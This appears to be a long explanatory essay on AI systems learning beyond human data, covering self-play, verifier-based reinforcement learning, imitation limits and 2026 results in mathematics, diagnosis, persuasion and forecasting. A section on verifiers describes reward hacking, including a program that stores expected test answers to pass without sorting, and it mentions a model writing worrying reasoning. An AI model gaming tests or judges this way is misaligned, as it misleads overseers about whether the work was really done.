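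After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. It ran on one machine with 4 of Google's AI chips, while the earlier version used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero network that trained for 40 days then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which was stronger than the version that beat Lee, had used human games in training, and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

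Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later favored previously unknown variations. It learned very late about "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

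The network accounts for only part of this strength. The larger network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search but 3,055 without it, well below the 3,739 of the version that beat Lee.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi, where it reached superhuman play within 24 hours. All these games have exact rules that a computer can simulate very fast, and every finished game has a definite result, but most useful work has neither such rules nor definite results. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with structured problems such as protein folding. AlphaFold later succeeded at protein folding, but it didn't use self-play because folding has no opponent and no rule for deciding a winner. Self-play can also leave gaps in a program's skill, and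 people have since found ways to beat strong Go programs.

### Training a language model with a verifier

A network can learn from maths problems with known answers much as it learns from the results of games. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a model called R1-Zero this way. DeepSeek began with a language model that had only learned to predict text and gave it no worked solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each maths or coding problem, showing its working. A program compared each final maths answer with the correct one, or ran the code against tests, and also checked that the answer followed the required format.

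The training procedure then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

Here r is the answer's reward, A is its advantage, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The advantages below assume that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and they leave out the format reward.

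| Right answers out of 16 | Mean | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | none to score |

Training reinforces a success more strongly when the network rarely solves that problem. Comparing answers within a group also removes the need for a second network, about as large as the first, which older methods use to estimate how well an answer should do.

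A simplified case shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the model has two methods for a problem, only one of which works, and it picks that one 25% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 3. With a suitable step size, each update multiplies those odds by e^s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. At first s is 0.43, so the odds rise from 0.33 to 0.51 and the probability from 25% to 34%. If later groups also turn out as expected, the next three updates raise the probability to 45%, 58% and then 69%. DeepSeek took far smaller steps, limited how much each update could change an answer's probability, and penalised the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

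Over 10,400 training updates, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers to roughly 200,000 problems. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the human competitors' average. The model's answers also became much longer. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. No engineer had instructed it to do this, but longer and more careful working earned more reward.

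R1-Zero still relied partly on human examples. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained many traces of reasoning, and that some web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could therefore produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from at the start, which a randomly initialised network would not have done.

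The method spread quickly. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training with a verifier as the dominant way to improve reasoning models after pretraining, and DeepSeek's group comparison as the standard algorithm for it.

### A model that sets its own problems

People still had to collect R1-Zero's problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that step by having one model both write problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output. The model sees two of these and has to work out the third. For instance, it might get a program that reverses a list and the output [3, 2, 1], and have to find an input that produces that output. When the program is missing, the model sees several examples of inputs and outputs. The system runs the code in Python to check that each problem is valid and each solution is correct.

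The model also earns a reward for the problems it writes. It attempts each problem several times, and if its success rate is p, the reward is

1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

A problem that the model solves in four out of eight attempts therefore earns a reward of 0.5, and one it solves once earns 0.875. Problems that it always or never solves earn nothing. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest problems that the model can solve at all, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. It could also encourage problems that are solvable mainly by luck.

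Practice on these programming puzzles raised average mathematics scores by 10.9 points for one model with 7 billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. Models trained on programming problems supplied by people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. The best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher, averaged over coding and mathematics, than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

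The "zero" in the name refers only to the data used in this stage of training. The model had already learned from human text, and Zhao and colleagues chose Python and the types of puzzle. The model decided what to practise within those limits. Zhao and colleagues also reported that one version, built on Meta's Llama, occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, and they concluded that such training needs safety work.

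### What AutoML-Zero discovered

AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero and Absolute Zero all use learning methods that people designed. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) at Google tried to find the learning method itself by automatic search. They wrote out 65 basic operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. They deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning.

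Each candidate program had three parts. One set up the memory, one made a prediction, and one changed the memory after receiving the right answer. The search kept a population of these programs, which were empty at the start of the main experiments. In each cycle it removed the oldest program, picked a few others at random, copied the best of them and changed the copy at random, for example by inserting an instruction. Useful changes tended to survive because programs that contained them were copied more often.

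Random guessing would have been hopeless. Even after Real and colleagues had narrowed the options, only about one random program in ten million matched a standard method for fitting a straight-line relationship. For their largest experiments, they ran 10,000 processes. At the reported speeds of 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second per processor core, these would test roughly 9 to 43 trillion programs in five days.

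In one experiment, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network that learned by backpropagation. In another, it evolved programs to tell apart two kinds of object in small photographs. The best program classified 84.06% of new pictures correctly, compared with 82.22% for a two-layer network designed by people. It used several techniques researchers already knew, such as adding noise to the input and combining the weights from different stages of training.

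People gave AutoML-Zero the mathematical operations, the three-part layout, the labelled pictures and the score, so it did not invent mathematics unaided. In the experiment that found backpropagation, they also restricted the operations to those a two-layer network needs, fixed the length of the program, and generated the data with networks of the same kind. *DeepMind Built an AI That Invents*, a popular essay, uses similar language about a later DeepMind system that found its own reinforcement learning algorithms, calling it "an AI that invents better AI".

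Real and colleagues showed that a simple process of variation and selection can assemble a working learning algorithm from elementary parts. Calling this "inventing mathematics" overstates the result. The search produced programs that scored well, but it did not prove anything about them, and backpropagation had already been known for decades. The researchers had to simplify the evolved code and test it piece by piece to work out what it did. The search space also had no loops, so the search would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

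All four systems lacked something that people normally provide, and all four relied on people for something else:

| System | What it did without | What people supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games | The rules of Go, the network design and the search method |
| R1-Zero | Worked solutions during reinforcement learning | Text for pretraining, problems, correct answers and tests |
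| Absolute Zero | Problems from people | A model pretrained on human text, Python and the types of puzzle |
| AutoML-Zero | A ready-made learning algorithm | Labelled pictures, 65 operations, the program layout and the score |

In each case people also decided what counted as success. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had no way to pursue a goal other than winning at Go. These results don't show networks choosing their own goals, but a system can become better than people at a task that people chose for it.

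### Work that no program can check

A program can check whether a sum is right but not whether a eulogy is moving. *SARL* (2026) calls this a "bottleneck of verifiability". R1-Zero, for example, scored 77.9% on the AIME, a mathematics competition, but only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers to ordinary requests with another model's. Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

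DeepSeek went back to using examples and judgements to turn R1-Zero's method into a usable product, R1. It collected thousands of conversational demonstrations and trained a separate network to predict which of two answers was more helpful, using 66,000 pairs that another DeepSeek model had judged. R1 scored 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while its AIME result hardly changed, at 79.8%. R1 learned to reason mostly from the verifier and to be helpful mostly from other kinds of training.

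A learned judge creates a problem that researchers call reward hacking, in which the model finds answers that score well without being good. If the judge slightly prefers confident answers, the model will find that preference over millions of attempts. DeepSeek used its learned judges only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates because it found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. It avoided using learned judges for mathematics and code.

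Automatic checks can fail in the same way. If three tests check a sorting program, a program that stores the three expected answers will pass without sorting anything. Faulty reasoning can also lead to a correct final answer. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reduced such shortcuts by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. They could do this because they had generated the problems and knew every step, but the steps of most real problems aren't known in advance.

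Researchers are trying to extend the method to tasks without a strict check. *SARL* rewards the structure of a model's reasoning, which requires no answer key, though well-organised reasoning can still be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) uses the model to judge how well its own answer fits a reference answer, and can give partial credit where a strict check would give none. Somebody still has to supply the reference answer, and a model that is mistaken about a subject may repeat the mistake in its grading.

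DeepSeek expects machines to surpass people at any task that a verifier can evaluate effectively, however complex. That seems too strong, since a verifier doesn't help if the model never produces a right answer. But it does suggest that machines' leads over people will be larger in mathematics and programming than in management or literature.

### New abilities or existing ones

A model can't learn from a problem it always fails, because if all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero. Training with a verifier may therefore only make a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally.

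Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the models they started from when given one try, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 tries.

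Training can raise a model's success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many tries. Suppose a model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the model now almost always uses the method that works for A. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 tries at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one could solve only A.

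Yue and colleagues checked whether the original models had succeeded through lucky guesses by reading their working for the hardest problems they had solved. In a set of school-level problems, the original model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, so guessing was not the main explanation. They concluded that the original model limited what the trained one could do.

*OMEGA* (2025) found similar limits. Reinforcement learning made models much better at individual mathematical skills, often raising their accuracy above 69%. But the models mostly failed when a problem required two of those skills together, and they almost never solved problems that required a new strategy.

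Other experiments show real gains. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 26 from 3, 5 and 7. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems joined in pairs and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after the same training on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

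Zhang and colleagues offer a convincing way to reconcile these results. They built small models of 100 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. During pretraining, the models saw arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable but did not let them solve anything new, even in 128 tries. Training on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, did let them solve new ones, including some with 15 to 20 operations that they could almost never solve before. The largest gain was 42 percentage points.

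The models also needed a little earlier exposure to the subject. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to a new context, such as a school instead of a zoo, when problems set in that context made up 0.1% of the pretraining examples or less, but it succeeded at 1%. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models which had seen examples of two-part problems could learn to solve chains of three to five parts, whereas models without those examples made no progress despite having each separate skill. It notes that another group got the opposite result, so it is still unclear how much earlier exposure a model needs.

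Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a practical way to help models learn from problems they always get wrong. They identified problems that a model could barely solve or just failed to solve in 256 tries, showed it worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the models solved 9.8 percentage points more problems within 256 tries than at the start, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered the figure by 0.5 points. The result supports further progress from a few examples, but it counts against full independence because the examples came from a teacher.

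The small amount of information in the rewards also supports Yue's side. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, so the marks on R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers add up to at most about 0.7 megabytes, while the model had already been trained on tens of terabytes of text. So little feedback could not have taught it mathematics from nothing. But AlphaGo Zero did learn Go from nothing with only 4.9 million game results, because its search extracted so much more from the rules. Computation can turn a small amount of feedback into a great deal of skill when the system can explore the consequences of its choices.

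AlphaGo Zero also shows why "the ability was already there" can be a weak objection. Its untrained network gave every move some probability, so with enough attempts it could have played a perfect game by chance, but nobody would say it could already play Go. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only abilities that appear within a realistic number of tries. Even so, a solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it, and making it dependable is most of what people mean by learning.

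Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer and fairly short training. Models solved open mathematical problems in 2026, which makes it hard to argue that learning without human examples has a low limit. But better pretraining also contributed to their success, and the companies haven't said how much came from each kind of training.

### The case for learning from experience

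In 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems would become superhuman by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. Human text has taken models a long way, but it can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. The paper follows on from Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, that essay argued that methods that use large amounts of computation eventually beat methods that build in human insight.

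Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously for months or years, whereas current systems handle short, separate conversations. They also want rewards to come from the environment rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. *Learning from Experience* (2026), a summary of the essay, gives the example of a health assistant that tracks someone's sleep for months and refines its advice. Its reward would depend on measured sleep instead of whether a rater thinks the advice sounds sensible.

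The argument about discovery is sound. A system that can run experiments has a dependable way to find out whether a new drug works, which a system that only imitates existing text lacks. But two difficulties remain.

Trial and error is usually slower outside games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. If one month of one patient's sleep counts as a game, a health assistant would need about 400,000 patients for a year to collect as many results. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do that. Nobody could collect that many results from building nuclear reactors or governing a country, where each trial takes years and failures can do serious harm. Simulators would help only to the extent that they are accurate.

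The other difficulty is choosing the reward. An assistant rewarded for its user's hours of sleep might score well by recommending sedatives. Measurements from the world are harder to manipulate than a human judge's opinion, but someone still has to decide which measurements matter and how to weigh them. An agent that learns for years also has more time to find loopholes in the reward.

### How much data people and networks need

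A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. R1-Zero's underlying model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

Networks learn language poorly from as few words as a child encounters. The 2022 scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that even an infinitely large network would have a loss of about 3.9 after reading 100 million words once. It would give the correct next token a typical probability of 2%, compared with about 14% for their Chinchilla model. This applies the formula far outside the range they tested, so the figures are only rough, but a 12-year-old plainly has a much better command of language than such a network would.

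Part of the gap comes from an unequal comparison. A child also sees, touches and asks questions, and is born with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The model gains a working knowledge of law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages, which no child has. Neither difference seems enough to explain a factor of 100,000. People probably do learn more from each example, but nobody knows exactly how.

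Self-play also needs far more games than a human player does. A professional who played five games of Go a day for 50 years would finish about 91,000. AlphaGo Zero played its first 4.9 million games, more than fifty times as many, in three days.

This kind of inefficiency matters little when a computer can easily produce more data, as it can for board games, program tests and formal proofs, but it is a serious problem when data is scarce, as with a rare disease with 200 recorded cases or the customs of a single office. A trained model can partly compensate by learning within a conversation, where a few examples are often enough. GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 quickly, which suggests that training on an enormous amount of text had made it a fast learner of some new things, much as schooling does for people.

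### Learning after release

The main technical obstacle to learning while in use is that new training can damage old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a unit with a single weight might estimate delivery times from distance. In the city, a van takes 0.5 hours to travel 10 kilometres, so training sets the weight to 0.5. The delivery firm then moves to the mountains, where the same distance takes an hour, and further training changes the weight to 1. The unit's estimates for the city are now twice the correct value.

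A large network has enough weights to learn to drive both in the city and on mountain roads. But if the new data contain only mountain roads, the loss doesn't penalise mistakes about the city, and the update may change weights that city driving depends on. Mixing old examples in with the new ones works, but developers must keep the old data and pay to train on them again. Cai and colleagues point out that even adding reasoning skills from a stronger model can cause forgetting when developers don't control the mixture carefully.

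Neural networks don't always forget old skills as they learn new ones. Earlier research had suggested that forgetting might be a problem in self-play training, but Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout. It probably helped that every game of Go uses the same basic skills, so the program kept practising them, whereas a language model trained for a month on tax returns would get no practice in poetry.

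Companies also have practical reasons to freeze a model. They test it before release, and the results no longer apply once its weights change. Malicious users could teach a shared model falsehoods, and one customer's secrets could turn up in its answers to another. Giving each customer a separate copy would limit the damage, but it would cost more and would stop the copies from learning from each other.

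Developers therefore update language models mostly by training and releasing new versions, and let a model keep notes between releases. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferred format, but less well for skills, since reading a page of advice on negotiating doesn't make someone a good negotiator.

Continual learning is already a selling point in narrower products. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) described an MVTec feature that lets factory inspection software adapt as production changes. Inspection software has few other abilities to lose, and a factory can test them all after each update. Testing a language model this way is harder because it has thousands of abilities and nobody has a complete list of them.

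## Whether a network can outdo the people it learned from

A language model learns by predicting what people write, which might seem to limit it to writing as well as they do. If 20% of the sums in its training text are wrong, a perfect predictor of that text would also get 20% of its sums wrong, because it has learned to expect some wrong answers. This objection applies to every leading language model, but not to AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games.

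Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that a model trained to imitate a group of experts can't beat the best of them if it picks its answers at random in the proportions it learned. In their set-up, each question goes to an expert picked at random, and the model learns to reproduce the resulting mix of answers exactly. If three experts score 60%, 70% and 80%, the model scores their average, 70%, and an average can't be higher than the best expert's score. Developers can also choose a model's answers in other ways, which the proof doesn't cover.

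### Averaging out mistakes

Three judges who are each right 70% of the time can do better by voting, provided that their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability

0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784,

or 78.4% of the time. A majority of eleven such judges would be right 92% of the time.

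Voting can also fail. If three judges choose independently between two verdicts and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time. And if all three learned from the same faulty textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one judge.

A single model can get the effect of a vote through a setting called temperature. A temperature of τ raises the probability of each option to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 40% of players find the strong move in a chess position, and the rest split evenly among three different blunders. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates these players plays the strong move 40% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 57% of the time, and near zero it almost always does. This works even though most of the players blunder, because no single blunder is as common as the strong move.

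Zhang and colleagues tested this on real chess games. They made three sets from about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023, capping player ratings at 1,000 in the first set, 1,300 in the second and 1,500 in the third. They trained a small language model of 50 million parameters on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without giving it the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

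At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,000 could expect about 5% of the points against an opponent that strong. The advantage disappeared at high temperatures.

It also disappeared for the third model, which never outplayed the 1,500-rated players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its training data lacked variety. In common positions, the moves in the 1,500 set varied less than those in the other two sets. Weak players make scattered mistakes, which cancel out, but better players more often share the same ones. A 1,000-rated player is something like a 1,500-rated player with random errors added, but random errors alone don't explain the gap between 1,500-rated and 2,000-rated players. This explanation fits the theory, although the researchers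 could measure variety only in positions that come up often, and most middle-game positions are unique.

The improvement came mainly from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This pattern fits amateur chess, where one blunder often decides the game.

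This is enough to refute the claim that an imitator can never beat its teachers, but a rating of 1,500 is still ordinary for an amateur and about 2,000 points below the best chess engines. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

### Combining knowledge and selecting attempts

A model can also outscore the experts it learned from when they are good at different things. Suppose a test has four options per question, and half the questions are about law and half about chemistry. A lawyer gets all the law questions right and guesses at the rest, and a chemist does the reverse, so each scores 62.5% on average. A model that learned from both would give the right option a probability of 62.5% on every question and each wrong option 12.5%. At a low temperature, it would pick the most probable option each time and score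 100%.

A network with both kinds of knowledge can also make connections that neither expert would. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers, have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers didn't cite each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later supported the idea. A person can read only a tiny fraction of what has been published, so many more such connections have probably not been made.

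To solve a problem that everyone gets wrong, a model has to try many times and keep the best attempt, because neither averaging nor pooling helps. If 3 out of 300 attempts at a proof are correct, a proof checker would keep them, but a vote would probably discard them.

Averaging people's answers works when most of them are nearly right, but it suppresses unusual answers. When the right answer is unusual, selection can find it, given varied attempts and some way to recognise success. Developers can also train a model on its successful attempts, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, so that the next round starts from a higher level. The model starts from what it learned from human text, but that text doesn't fix how far it can improve.

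### Mathematics in 2026

Open problems are a good test of the imitation objection because nobody has written down the answers for a model to copy. OpenAI's models took 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved such problems.

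*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, solved another Millennium problem on 20 November by proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Since Alpöge worked with the models, the proof is stronger evidence of what a mathematician and a network can do together than of what a network can do alone.

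OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence on that point. Retraction Watch counted 722 manuscripts, which contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give these figures:

- OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model, which made progress on about 9% of them.
- It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%.
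- The results included 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important open ones, which AI systems had helped to rank.
- 42% came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs.
- OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

A success rate of 9% is higher than the mathematicians' rate, which was zero because the list contained only open problems. But choosing the problems this way makes the comparison unfair to the mathematicians. If two equally good solvers could each solve a random half of all problems, each could solve half of the problems the other couldn't, and would look like the better solver on a list of only those problems.

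The number of problems resolved makes it hard to explain the results away like this. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. These problems had attracted the most attention, so the models were competing with a profession's combined efforts over decades, not with one solver who happened to have different strengths.

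Blind trial and error couldn't find a long proof. A proof with 1,000 steps and ten options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible routes, far more than any computer could try, so a model needs very good judgement about which few to explore. Some people still attribute the models' results to brute force. *Mathocalypse* (Stewartson, 2026), for example, describes thousands of chatbots trying combinations of existing ideas until one passes every check. But Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. That is far too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents, which OpenAI had used for earlier results.

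Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, where brute force would be most useful because one odd case is enough to disprove a general statement. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

At least some of the proofs combine distant areas of mathematics. In a comment in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. The model had learned the trick from human papers but applied it to problems where no person had used it.

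Proving theorems is only a narrow measure of usefulness. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a slightly faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, but the saving is too small for anyone to deploy it soon. Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once people, or other AI systems, understand the new ideas. Mathematics has usually become useful this way, often over decades.

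### Medical diagnosis

A doctor has to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and what the answers mean. Microsoft simulated this process and published the results in Science in October 2026. In its system, MAI-DxO, several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, challenge one another and weigh the value of each test against its cost.

The Korean news report *Better than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) describes how MAI-DxO compared with physicians. On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, while physicians were right 22% of the time without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

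Pooled knowledge probably explains much of the lead on the journal's cases. The journal picks instructive and often rare cases, so a physician may never have seen the disease, while a language model's training text covers nearly all such diseases. The physicians were also generalists, and as TechCrunch pointed out, hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and the system's lead on them is still very large, at 33 percentage points.

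But both results come from written cases. A doctor at the bedside also notices that a patient looks grey or is leaving something out, and the simulation had no patient to look at. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which should help answer that question.

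### Persuasion and forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people might already be close to the limit in such areas. No amount of intelligence can predict an event that depends on chance, and people have good reason to resist being talked into something that harms them.

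*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted it.

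| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. After the coaching, they made about 54% more factual claims but were only slightly more persuasive, and that small gain could easily be chance.

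AI's advantage came from volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write at the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

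This is another answer to the imitation objection. A model that argued exactly as well as a human debater, message for message, would still win by writing five times as much. Nobody has to slow the model down outside an experiment, so it would keep this advantage in practice, even if some people might call it cheating. But the difference in volume makes the result poor evidence of any deeper understanding of people.

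When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

These experiments refute any general claim that AI can't out-persuade trained people in writing. They don't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, because changing your mind about a policy is not acting against your own interests. The fourth experiment comes closer, because participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person and the AI 21.3 pence more. Giving money away is against one's financial interest, but few people regard a small gift to a children's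 charity as a harm. Trying to talk people out of their savings would be a better test, but no ethics committee would allow it.

Forecasting has no comparable result. Researchers usually score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, on the Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, scored 0.081 and the best language model scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in about late 2026. Models have improved greatly since October 2025, so those scores don't show who leads in December 2026, but they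 do show that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting was correct when they made it.

Their point about chance limits how large any lead could become. If an event really has an 80% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 80%, and its average score is

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

A superintelligence could not predict a chance event better than people can unless it knew something that changed the odds. Nobody knows how much of the uncertainty in world politics comes from chance and how much comes from people failing to use available information. If it is mostly chance, machines may beat the best human forecasters by only a little.

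### Judging research proposals

People still seem to lead at deciding which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an AI model wrote proposals for research on AI safety, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points. A model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each pair, so guessing would score 50%.

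The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would score 77%. The test had only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and even the best score was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

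This result should be read with caution. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that the models did very little thinking and couldn't search the web. Neither the researchers nor the models were giving a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, when the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

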